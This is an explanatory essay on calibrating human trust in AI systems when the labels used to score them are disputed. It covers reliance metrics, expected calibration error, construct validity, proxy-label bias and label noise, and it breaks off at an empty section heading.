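# Calibrated trust in AI when the ground-truth labels are contested

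## What does it mean to trust an AI system to the right degree?

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how well the system does the task people give it. The idea predates present-day AI. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers first applied it to autopilots, plant controllers and ship navigation. It now applies wherever a person makes a decision with advice from a model, as when a judge sees a risk score before setting bail or a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked. Too much trust leads people to repeat the model's mistakes, and too little leads them to reject good advice.

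Judging whether a person trusts a model too much requires knowing how good the model is. Researchers usually measure this by comparing the model's outputs with labels, the recorded answers for a set of past cases, such as who was guilty, which tumour was malignant, or which comment broke the rules. People dispute the labels for many of the tasks where AI advice matters most.

### Trust and reliance

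Most of the vocabulary goes back to a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*, which defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching the autopilot on or taking the advice. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in. A questionnaire about trust and a log of what people did therefore measure different things.

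Lee and See describe calibration as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. The failures that worried Lee and See were mostly obvious. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

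Their account makes two distinctions that matter for AI. Trust has good resolution when it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and it has specificity when it applies to particular functions rather than the whole machine. A lawyer who trusts a language model to tidy prose but not to find precedents has specific trust. Capability is narrower than trustworthiness, the property of a system that justifies trusting it. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, trace that term to research on trust between people, where it covers benevolence and integrity as well as ability. Calibrated trust, as used here, concerns ability.

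### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Experimenters give people a series of decisions with AI advice and count both kinds of error. *From Text to Trust* (2025), an experiment in which people predicted incomes and reoffending with a model's help, uses the simplest measures. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the person followed, and under-reliance is the share of its right recommendations that the person overrode.

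The rule wrongly counts people as over-reliant when they would have made the same mistake without the AI's advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments, give formulas that divide by all cases of initial disagreement, whether or not the AI was right.

The choice makes a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and wrong on 30. Before seeing its advice, a person disagrees with it on 20 of the 30 cases it gets wrong and 30 of the 70 it gets right. After seeing the advice, the person switches from a right answer to a wrong one in 5 of those 20 cases and keeps a wrong answer in 14 of those 30. The person changes no answers where the two already agreed.

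| Counting rule | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases (*From Text to Trust*) | 15 of 30 = 50% | 14 of 70 = 20% |
| Initial disagreements, split by whether the AI was right (*Adjust for Trust*) | 5 of 20 = 25% | 14 of 30 = 47% |
| All initial disagreements together (Raees and Papangelis) | 5 of 50 = 10% | 14 of 50 = 28% |

This person's main fault is over-reliance if the rates are calculated over all cases, but under-reliance if they are calculated in either of the other ways. A reported rate of over-reliance therefore doesn't mean much without knowing the denominator.

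### Calibrated scores

Statisticians use "calibration" for something else, a property of probability scores that involves no user at all. A score has statistical calibration if, of the cases with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. Write *S* for the score and *Y* for the label, with *Y* = 1 for a positive case. The condition is then

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = p) = p \quad \text{for every score } p \text{ that the model gives.}$$

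Many models choose among several classes and attach a confidence to the choice. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call such a model calibrated if, among its predictions with confidence *p*, a share *p* match the label. If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should match their labels.

The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the *n* predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

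$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, acc is the share of them that match the label, and conf is their mean confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example in which a model sorts nine pictures into cats, dogs and toads. With five bins of equal width, two are empty and the other three have these values.

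| Confidence | Pictures | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2) / 9, or about 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) changes with the choice of bins, and a model can have a low ECE without being useful. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats. A model that labels every picture "cat" with 0.7 confidence has an ECE of zero, but its output doesn't help a user tell which pictures show cats. Even so, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes ECE as the measure commonly reported in scientific publications.

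A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small early neural network with a much deeper one and found the deeper one more accurate but far more overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models, the newest from 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

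### From a calibrated score to calibrated trust

Calibrated scores are meant to help people decide when to trust a model. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 75% of a certain kind of case right. If the model's confidence is calibrated, she should follow it when its confidence is 0.9 and rely on her own judgement when it is 0.6, at least if she is about equally accurate in both sets of cases. Guo and colleagues had something like this in mind when they recommended good confidence estimates as a way to establish trustworthiness with the user. Michael and colleagues add the condition that the user must believe the stated confidence indicates accuracy.

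Calibration can describe how well a model's scores match the labels or how well a person's trust matches a system's performance, and either can be present without the other. A mill operator can trust a controller to the right degree even if it never outputs a probability, and a user can ignore a model's scores even if they are perfectly calibrated.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether better calibration changes how much people trust a model. They showed several versions of a model's rain forecasts, each to 30 online workers. Recalibrating the model cut its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008, but workers who saw the improved forecasts reported about as much trust as the others. A second trial, with predictions of loan repayment, gave the same result. A modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of 30.

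Users often don't see a model's confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from a language model's written explanation how likely its answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models tested are now well out of date, but users still have to guess from the prose when a model's probabilities aren't shown. Calibrated trust also doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, but that this alone was not enough to improve their decisions.

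### Correct according to what?

All of these measures require a judgment about whether the AI was correct in each case. Over-reliance is a count of cases in which the AI was wrong, and the accuracy term in ECE is a count of predictions that match the label. Visser and colleagues describe the ideal as relying on a system only if it is correct. Lee and See write of capabilities instead, but the capability of a system that only classifies or predicts depends largely on how often it is correct.

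Measured calibration depends on the labels even in the nine pictures. For one of them, the model predicted "toad" with confidence 0.92, and the label was "dog". If the animal really was a toad and someone had typed the wrong word, correcting the label would raise accuracy in the top bin from 67% to 100%, turn the overconfidence there into underconfidence, and lower ECE from 0.104 to 0.082, all without any change to the model.

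Sometimes the ground truth is well established. In one test, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. They scored the answers against United States life tables. On the hardest version, the models' estimates averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Errors in the death records are unlikely to explain that gap.

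Other fields have hardly any verdicts on whether an AI's output was correct. In March 2026 the New York courts adopted a policy on AI in court filings, with a model rule under which users must understand each tool's "capabilities and limitations". Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that this amounts to a duty of appropriate reliance, and that the error rates users need to meet it do not exist. Part of the difficulty is that nothing in a draft points to a controlling case it leaves out, whereas anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case is real. The remedy is to collect a record of the tools' errors, including omissions.

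Calibrating trust is harder when a record exists but people doubt it. The target outcome, *Y\**, is what the decision-maker cares about, and the proxy label, *Y*, is the recorded value that stands in for it. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists typical pairs: medical need and the cost of care, reoffending and rearrest, job performance and a supervisor's review. Researchers can check calibration only against *Y*, but the person taking the advice needs to know about *Y\**. If exactly 70 of 100 defendants with a score of 0.7 are rearrested, the score is calibrated for rearrest, but the number who reoffended may be different.

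The gap between labels and what happened affects the scoring of people as well as models. Participants in *From Text to Trust* predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a model that was 62% accurate. Data of this kind come from arrests or charges, so they miss undetected offences. A defendant might reoffend without being caught. If the model predicted that he would not reoffend and a participant overrode it, the usual scoring would count this as under-reliance on good advice, even though the participant was right.

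### Three ways to contest a label

People may mean different things when they call a label wrong. Sometimes a fact exists and somebody recorded it wrongly, as when a biopsy shows a malignant tumour but a clerk enters the code for a benign one. Here *Y\** has a definite value, and the remedy is to recover it through a second reading, an audit of a sample, or, if the error rate is known, a statistical correction.

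In other cases the record is accurate but measures the wrong thing. A hospital's ledger records exactly what a patient's care cost, but the doctor wants to know how ill the patient is. Checking the ledger for errors won't tell her that. She needs a different measure, or an argument that cost tracks illness closely enough for her purpose.

Sometimes no single answer is right. Two moderators can disagree about whether a joke about religion is toxic without either having misread it. Pavlovic observes that the common measures of calibration all assume that ground-truth labels are available, although annotators may disagree justifiably and permanently. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make a similar point about reliance, since people now ask language models for advice on relationships and careers, where no benchmark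 for a correct answer exists. In such cases it is doubtful that *Y\** has a single value. One can instead record how judgements vary across people, or decide whose judgement counts.

Confusing these complaints is harmful because a remedy for one can make another worse. A majority vote is a sensible way to correct for annotators' accidental errors, but when they disagree about the joke, it removes the minority's view and leaves a label that looks like undisputed fact. All three complaints can also apply to a single label. A rearrest record may mix up two men with the same name, it omits crimes the police never detected, and it may include conduct that people disagree about counting as reoffending.

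Advice to trust an AI system as much as its record deserves assumes that the record shows how well the system does its task. When people dispute the labels used to score the system, three questions remain open: whether there is still a right degree of trust, how far statistics and better measurement can determine it, and whether the rest depends on who has the standing to say what is correct.

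## When is a label a valid measure of what people care about?

Job performance, medical need and toxicity are constructs, concepts that people cannot observe directly and have to measure through indicators such as a supervisor's rating, a hospital bill or a moderator's verdict. Whether such an indicator is a good enough label depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it captures the construct. Psychologists and educational testers debated construct validity for decades before anyone trained models on such labels.

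### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same result, and valid if the result is right. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, the paper that brought this vocabulary to research on algorithmic fairness, begin with a person's height. Each measurement is the true height *h* plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

With a decent ruler, the errors average zero, so the mean of many measurements approaches the true height *h*. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their heights, and men exaggerate more. If the errors average *b*, the mean of many reports approaches *h* + *b*, and collecting more doesn't remove the bias.

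Having five annotators label each comment instead of one reduces the effect of slips. But if all five misread a dialect as rude, the extra labels only make a wrong answer look better supported. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' output, makes the same distinction, treating random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.

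Poor reliability can show that a measure is bad. Many American school districts rate teachers with value-added models, which use changes in pupils' test scores. Jacobs and Wallach recall a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability rarely changes that much in a year, so at least one score was badly wrong. Two scores of 96 would have been more reassuring, but both could still have been wrong.

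### Measuring without a trusted standard

Testers used to validate a test by correlating it with a criterion, an outcome they already accepted as what they wanted to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses cases where no criterion is fully adequate. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist, when asked why he rated one patient as rigid, mentions that the man straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. If the test and the psychiatrist disagree, that alone doesn't show which is wrong.

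AI evaluation is often in this position when the labels are expert judgements, yet the usual scoring blames the model for every disagreement.

A measure can also come to deserve more trust than the standard that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer. People first took an interest in the rising column of mercury because it roughly matched what felt hot. But observers agreed on the readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading each time, and physicists eventually developed a theory of why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer over their own sense of heat. A model could in principle come to deserve more trust than its labels in the same way, but anyone claiming this would need evidence other than those labels.

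The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he names two ways an interpretation can fail. The measure may leave out part of the construct, which he calls construct underrepresentation, or it may pick up something extraneous, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers scores that are too low if the examiner wants to know how much history they know. The same scores may be good for predicting success in a job that requires both history and reading. Likewise, we can't judge whether a label is valid until we know what someone intends to conclude from it.

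### What counts as evidence of validity

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, including face validity (whether the results look plausible) and hypothesis validity (whether the results support what researchers already have reason to believe about the concept being measured).

A measure has content validity if it covers the construct and leaves out what doesn't belong. Value-added scores have poor content validity because there is more to teaching than raising test results. COMPAS, a risk tool in the American justice system, has the same problem. Its documentation defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. People may also disagree about what the construct is. Jacobs and Wallach don't require them to settle this first, but want developers to state which understanding they are measuring.

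Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. For example, one fifth-grade teacher's low value-added score conflicted with excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. Agreement can also mislead when the measures share a flaw. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that also rely on arrests, but that correlation is weak evidence that any of them measures crime.

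A measure lacks discriminant validity if it tracks something it shouldn't, and it has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that weren't used to build it. Jacobs and Wallach find problems with both in a hospital model that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Only 18% of the patients it picked for extra help were Black, although racial differences in health might suggest a higher share. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health. Accuracy on new data therefore doesn't establish predictive validity, since a model may forecast costs very well even though costs are a poor guide to health.

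The remaining kind, consequential validity, is the most disputed. Messick made the consequences of using a test part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), objects that this confuses what a score means with whether anyone should use it. For example, whether a raised PSA level in a blood test indicates prostate cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows does any good.

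Cizek's separation is more useful for calibrating trust. Someone deciding how far to believe a score needs to know what it means, and can't learn that from the benefits of acting on it. Messick is closer to this view than the dispute suggests, because he treats harm as a measurement problem only when it comes from a flaw in the measure. But using a score can change what it means. When school districts used value-added scores to make decisions about jobs, some teachers began teaching to the test. A high score then became weaker evidence of good teaching, even where the formula stayed the same. Cizek allows that data from a test's use can bear on what it measures but thinks this is rare, though it is probably more common where people's livelihoods depend on the label.

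### Five ways for a label to mislead

Validity theory developed around tests, where the examiner usually has a score for everyone who sat the exam. Records of past decisions have further problems. Guerdan and colleagues classify these problems using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram contains the information available to the model (*X*), information that only the human decision-maker has (*Z*), the decision (*D*), the target outcome (*Y\**) and the proxy label (*Y*).

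For example, a firm might want a model to screen job applicants. *X* is the CV, *Z* is the impression an applicant makes at interview, and *D* is whether the firm hires them. The firm wants people who do the job well (*Y\**), but it has supervisors' ratings after a year (*Y*) on file.

**Measurement error** is the gap between *Y\** and *Y*. A supervisor may rate a charming but careless employee too highly.

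**Intervention effects** arise when the decision changes the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that improves a patient's health but raises their costs, so the proxy gets worse as the target improves. The firm might assign mentors to recruits who look likely to struggle. If mentoring works, those recruits will have good performance records, and a model trained on the records may then predict that similar people will do well without mentors.

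**Selective labels** are outcomes recorded only for people who received a certain decision. The firm has no ratings for applicants it turned away, just as courts can't observe whether a defendant they keep in jail would have been rearrested if released.

**Selection bias** makes that gap worse. Recruiters choose whom to hire, and they may have hired hardly anyone from certain backgrounds, which leaves the model few ratings to learn from for those groups. If the firm had hired by lottery, it would still lack ratings for the rejected applicants, but the people it hired would resemble them.

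**Confounding** occurs when something missing from the data affects both the decision and the outcome. Suppose 100 applicants have weak CVs. The firm hires the 20 who do best at interview, and 16 of them earn good ratings. Of the 80 it rejects, 24 would have earned good ratings if hired. Among those hired, 80% do well, but the figure for all 100 applicants is 40%. Adjusting for the CV doesn't help, because the firm chose among these applicants by their interviews, which aren't in the data. If recruiters had chosen only on facts in the CV, an analyst could have used the ratings of hired applicants to estimate how rejected applicants with similar CVs would have done, provided the firm had hired some applicants of every kind.

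The last four problems arise only when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it. They are mostly absent from annotation tasks, because a moderator's verdict doesn't change the words in a comment. Measurement error remains, since annotators' ratings are still a proxy for toxicity.

### What held-out data can and cannot test

Guerdan and colleagues divide the building of a predictive model into two steps. The first is a measurement model, a rule for estimating the target outcome from whatever the records contain:

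$$\hat{Y}^* = F_m(X, Z_r, D, Y)$$

Here $Z_r$ is any information that developers have but that won't be available when the model is in use. The second step is a prediction model, which estimates the result of the first from the information available at the time of the decision:

$$\hat{Y} = F_p(X)$$

Developers often skip the first step without noticing. If the firm trains directly on supervisors' ratings, it assumes that ratings and performance are the same thing, so its measurement model is $\hat{Y}^* = Y$. Guerdan and colleagues found the same assumption about labels in most experiments on AI-assisted decisions.

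Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are past cases they kept back from training. These cases contain *X*, *D* and *Y* but not *Y\**, so the test can measure only how well the prediction model matches the output of the measurement model. The hiring model would pass. If it gives every weak CV a score of 0.8, about 80% of the held-out employees with weak CVs will have good ratings, so the score is statistically calibrated and its expected calibration error is close to zero. But a recruiter who used that score to decide which applicants to interview would be badly misled, and even for the employees on file, the score doesn't indicate whether they deserved their ratings.

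Researchers can still examine a measurement model in other ways. They can train a model on one proxy, such as supervisor ratings, and check whether it also predicts others, such as sales or customer complaints. This has the same weakness as convergent validity, because the proxies may share a bias. A supervisor who dislikes an employee may rate her poorly and also assign her the worst customers. Researchers can also calculate how large the label error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Finally, they can add known errors to artificial data and check whether a method still gives accurate results, although this requires a guess about what real errors look like.

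The rule about held-out data has an exception when the held-out cases include a second measure of *Y\**. The firm could pay trained observers to watch 50 employees at work, then compare the observers' assessments with the ratings. The assessments would perhaps be a better measure, and the comparison could reveal errors in the ratings. Someone would still have to argue that the observers measured performance well, and the firm would learn nothing about the applicants it rejected.

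### The oracle test

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2018) proposes an "oracle test" to separate problems with a label from errors in predicting it. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what worries remain. The paper applies it to a tool that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicted whether a child would end up in foster care. Even with perfect predictions, a large worry remained, because placement in foster care is only a proxy for serious maltreatment and may be a closer proxy for some racial groups than for others.

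Suppose the hiring firm gets an oracle that knows what rating every applicant would receive after a year, including those it would otherwise turn away. Worries about small samples, missing interview notes and unrepresentative hires disappear. Several others don't:

- Supervisors see some of the work and miss the rest. An employee who quietly fixes colleagues' mistakes may get no credit for it.
- Ratings depend on who gives them. A lenient supervisor's "good" may be a strict one's "adequate", and some supervisors favour people like themselves.
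- The oracle predicts ratings under the firm's present arrangements. It can't tell the firm whether an applicant with a poor predicted rating would do well with better training.
- The firm may care about things that no rating covers, such as whether the new recruit will stay.

The first two are the failures Messick described, underrepresentation and irrelevant variance. The third is an intervention effect. The last is a disagreement about the goal, which better measurement of performance won't remove.

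The test also shows why a perfect record of predicting the label doesn't settle how much to trust a system. Suppose the oracle names 100 applicants who will earn good ratings, and all of them do, but 25 do the job badly and got their rating from a lenient supervisor. The oracle deserves complete trust as a forecaster of ratings, but a manager who wants good workers should expect it to be right about 75 times in 100. The test reveals only the problems that somebody thinks to raise, and it can't show how common they are. Estimating a figure like the 25 here takes evidence.

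### Is every ground truth constructed?

All this assumes that some labels are better than others. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) can sound like a challenge to that assumption. It argues that every set of reference labels results from human choices about equipment, categories, experts and sources, and that different choices would have produced a different ground truth. It finds this in direct measurement, expert judgement, crowd labelling and synthetic data.

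One of their cases is a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image from before it appeared and another from after, so some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh". In another, researchers trained a model to sort the Martian surface into 14 kinds of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When they merged the categories into five and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%.

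Högberg and colleagues reply to several objections. They argue that datasets are not simply records of natural fact, because other choices would have led to other data. They also argue that experts are neither infallible nor neutral instruments, because medical specialists disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier readings. They say more data would not remove the dependence on choices. Some people complain that documenting all those choices is too much work, but Högberg and colleagues reply that people need the documentation to use the labels properly.

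The reply about more data is right, just as collecting more dating profiles doesn't reveal people's true heights. The first two replies establish less. Measuring a crater in miles instead of kilometres changes the number, but nobody is disagreeing about the crater. Two radiologists who disagree about a scan show that reading scans is hard, but the patient still either has a tumour or doesn't. The crater catalogue also supports a more limited conclusion, because saying that it missed some genuinely fresh craters assumes that craters have an age, whatever the catalogue's makers chose to count.

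Part of the trouble is that researchers use "ground truth" in different senses. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (Offenhuber, 2025) finds that some use it for the best available measure of the outside world and others for whatever the labellers entered, while a third group rejects a single standard and treats disagreement among annotators as information. Whatever the labellers entered was obviously constructed, by people or machines. The best available measure may be constructed too, but we still have to ask how good it is, because a constructed measure can be a good one. A thermometer is as constructed as any dataset, and it measures temperature better than touch does.

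Högberg and colleagues want people to make better labels, and don't claim that all labels are equally bad. They propose "situated reliability", the idea that a set of labels is reliable only in a given context, and recommend building several ground truths for one problem and comparing the results. The Martian terrain example shows why this helps in calibrating trust. The rise from 74% to 92% doesn't mean that the second model is better at recognizing terrain, because confusing two kinds of terrain stops counting as an error once they share a category. Mission planners choosing a landing site can trust the 92% only if the five categories make all the distinctions the rover needs.

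The choices behind a label sometimes limit how wrong it can be. A popular dataset of mushrooms, with labels from a field guide, has two classes, edible and poisonous. Its makers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 mushrooms a 0.9 chance of being poisonous, and 90 of them carry that label, ten because nobody knew. If the other labels are right, between 80 and 90 of the mushrooms are poisonous. The label is good enough for a forager, because labeling an edible mushroom poisonous only means it gets left in the ground. A toxicologist who wants the actual rate needs to know which ten were unknown, which the dataset doesn't record.

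## How far can calibration to a biased label differ from calibration to the truth?

The mushroom labels are safe for a forager because the dataset labels every doubtful species poisonous. With most datasets, nobody knows so exactly where the labels are wrong. But anyone who knows how often each kind of error occurs can calculate the true risk for a given score.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) discusses a model that predicts diabetes from survey answers so that doctors can offer diagnostic tests to people at high risk. The survey asks whether respondents have been diagnosed with diabetes. A diagnosis is the proxy label, *Y*, for the target outcome, *Y\**, which is diabetes itself.

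### From recorded risk to true risk

Take everyone to whom the model gives a score of *s*, and let *r* be the share of them who have diabetes. Let *d* be the chance that someone in this group who has diabetes also has a diagnosis, and *f* the chance that someone without diabetes has a mistaken one. The people with a diagnosis are the detected cases plus the mistaken ones:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s) = r\,d + (1 - r)\,f$$

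If the score has statistical calibration against diagnoses, the left-hand side equals *s*. Solving for *r* gives the true risk:

$$r = \frac{s - f}{d - f}$$

This requires only that *d* and *f* differ. If they are equal, sick and healthy people are equally likely to have a diagnosis, and the records hold no information about the disease.

Now suppose, using invented figures, that doctors diagnose 75% of diabetes cases among people with health insurance and 50% among people without it, and never diagnose diabetes in someone who doesn't have it, so *f* = 0. In each group, 1,000 people have a score of 0.3 and 300 of them have a diagnosis, so the score is perfectly calibrated to both groups' records. But the 300 diagnosed insured people are only 75% of the insured cases, so there are 400 cases and the true risk is 0.4. The 300 diagnosed uninsured people are half of the uninsured cases, so there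 are 600 cases and the true risk is 0.6. An auditor who had only the diagnoses would report an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero for these people. Measured against the disease itself, the error is 0.1 for the insured and 0.3 for the uninsured.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) apply the same relation to crime. If the police make no false arrests, the recorded risk is the true risk of reoffending multiplied by the share of reoffenders they arrest.

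The formula also limits how far the two kinds of calibration can come apart. Subtracting the score from the true risk gives

$$r - s = r(1 - d) - (1 - r)f.$$

The first term represents the cases doctors missed, and the second represents the mistaken diagnoses. A score calibrated to the records can therefore understate the true risk by at most 1 − *d* and overstate it by at most *f*. If doctors find half of all cases and make no mistaken diagnoses, the error is largest at a score of 0.5, because everyone with that score has diabetes.

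The two kinds of error partly cancel, but how much depends on the score. With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, a score of 0.3 corresponds to a true risk of 0.29, while a score of 0.7 corresponds to a true risk of 0.86. Finding that a few scores are about right is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the scale is too.

### Random, class-dependent and case-dependent noise

How far the two differ depends on what makes a labeling error more likely. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) distinguishes errors that are completely random, errors that depend only on the true label, and errors that also depend on other features of the case.

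Noise is completely random when, for example, a clerk enters the wrong answer on one form in five, whatever the form says. Then *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2. Noise is class-dependent when it depends on the true label, as when doctors miss half of all diabetes cases but never diagnose diabetes by mistake. The table shows the score a model must give to be perfectly calibrated to each set of records.

| True risk | Score with 20% random errors | Score when half of true cases go unrecorded |
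|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Random label errors pull every score towards 0.5 but leave it on the same side of 0.5. With enough data, a flexible model can therefore learn to make the right yes-or-no predictions, although its confidence will be too low. Simple models may do much worse. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) notes that even mild noise of this kind can leave a linear model little better than guessing. The noise also makes models look less accurate than they are. A model that is right about 90% of cases will match only 74% of the labels if a random 20% of them are wrong, and people who go by that figure will trust the model too little.

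In an experiment in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), random label noise turned overconfidence into underconfidence. With clean training labels, the models' average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above their accuracy. It was 4.6 points below with 10% of the labels corrupted at random, 12.3 points below with 20%, and 24.3 points below with 40%. ECE was slightly better with 10% noise (6.4%) than with clean labels (7.0%), because the underconfidence was similar in size to the original overconfidence and ECE doesn't show the direction of an error. There was only one run at each noise level. The same errors also affected the labels used to adjust the models' confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noise on training from its effect on that adjustment.

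Class-dependent noise usually changes the predictions as well. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that a model which always predicts the likelier recorded label will predict the positive label only if the true risk is above (0.5 − *f*)/(*d* − *f*), which is the formula above with *s* = 0.5. For the insured, the cut-off is a true risk of 0.67. For the uninsured, the recorded risk never rises above 0.5, so diabetes is never the likelier recorded label, even for someone who certainly has it. Within each group, a higher score still means a higher true risk, so anyone who knows the error rates can restore the right predictions by lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.375 for the insured and 0.25 for the uninsured.

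However, the scores can rank people from different groups in the wrong order. An insured person with a score of 0.35 has a true risk of 0.47, while an uninsured person with a score of 0.3 has a true risk of 0.6. The label noise here is case-dependent, and it is also label bias because the errors differ systematically between groups. Mikhaeil and colleagues show for linear regression that when label errors correlate with a predictor, such as insurance, the model's prediction errors generally do too. Error rates may also vary within a group. Doctors probably miss mild diabetes more often than severe diabetes, so a single value of *d* for all uninsured people would be wrong at most scores.

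Researchers mostly study the easier kinds of label noise. Frénay and Kabán observed that most experiments added artificial noise to clean data, and that nobody knew which of the three types was most realistic.

### Why more records do not help

An analyst who has only the diagnoses can't tell which reading of a 0.3 score is correct. If doctors find 75% of cases, the true risk is 0.4, and if they find 50%, it is 0.6. Both produce 300 diagnoses per 1,000 people. A million more survey responses would make the 0.3 more precise but wouldn't show which reading is correct. Statisticians say that the true risk is not identified, meaning that different values fit the observable data equally well.

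Looking at the whole range of scores doesn't solve the problem. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give an example in which a model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an annotator says yes to a share 0.35 + 0.3*s* of the items with score *s*. Two accounts fit these answers exactly:

- The annotator has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, and the true risk is 0.25 + 0.5*s*. The model's true ECE is then 0.125.
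- The annotator has *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and the true risk is 0.3125 + 0.375*s*. The true ECE is then about 0.156.

Scoring the model directly against the annotator would give 0.175, which is wrong on both accounts.

The records still limit the possible values of *f* and *d*. The true risk is between 0 and 1, so the recorded risk must be between *f* and *d*. If 90% of the people with the highest score have a diagnosis, then doctors must find at least 90% of the cases among them. Some methods also use the highest recorded risk as an estimate of *d*. This works if the model can pick out some people who certainly have the disease, and if doctors are equally likely to find the disease in everyone else who has it. The second condition is doubtful, because the cases that are easiest for a model to detect are probably also the easiest for doctors.

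Accuracy has the same problem. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) finds that the most accurate classifier possible, called the Bayes classifier, can't be learned from noisy labels when the noise rates are unknown. The paper assumes noise that doesn't depend on the case, so it concerns the easier types of noise.

### Correcting for known error rates

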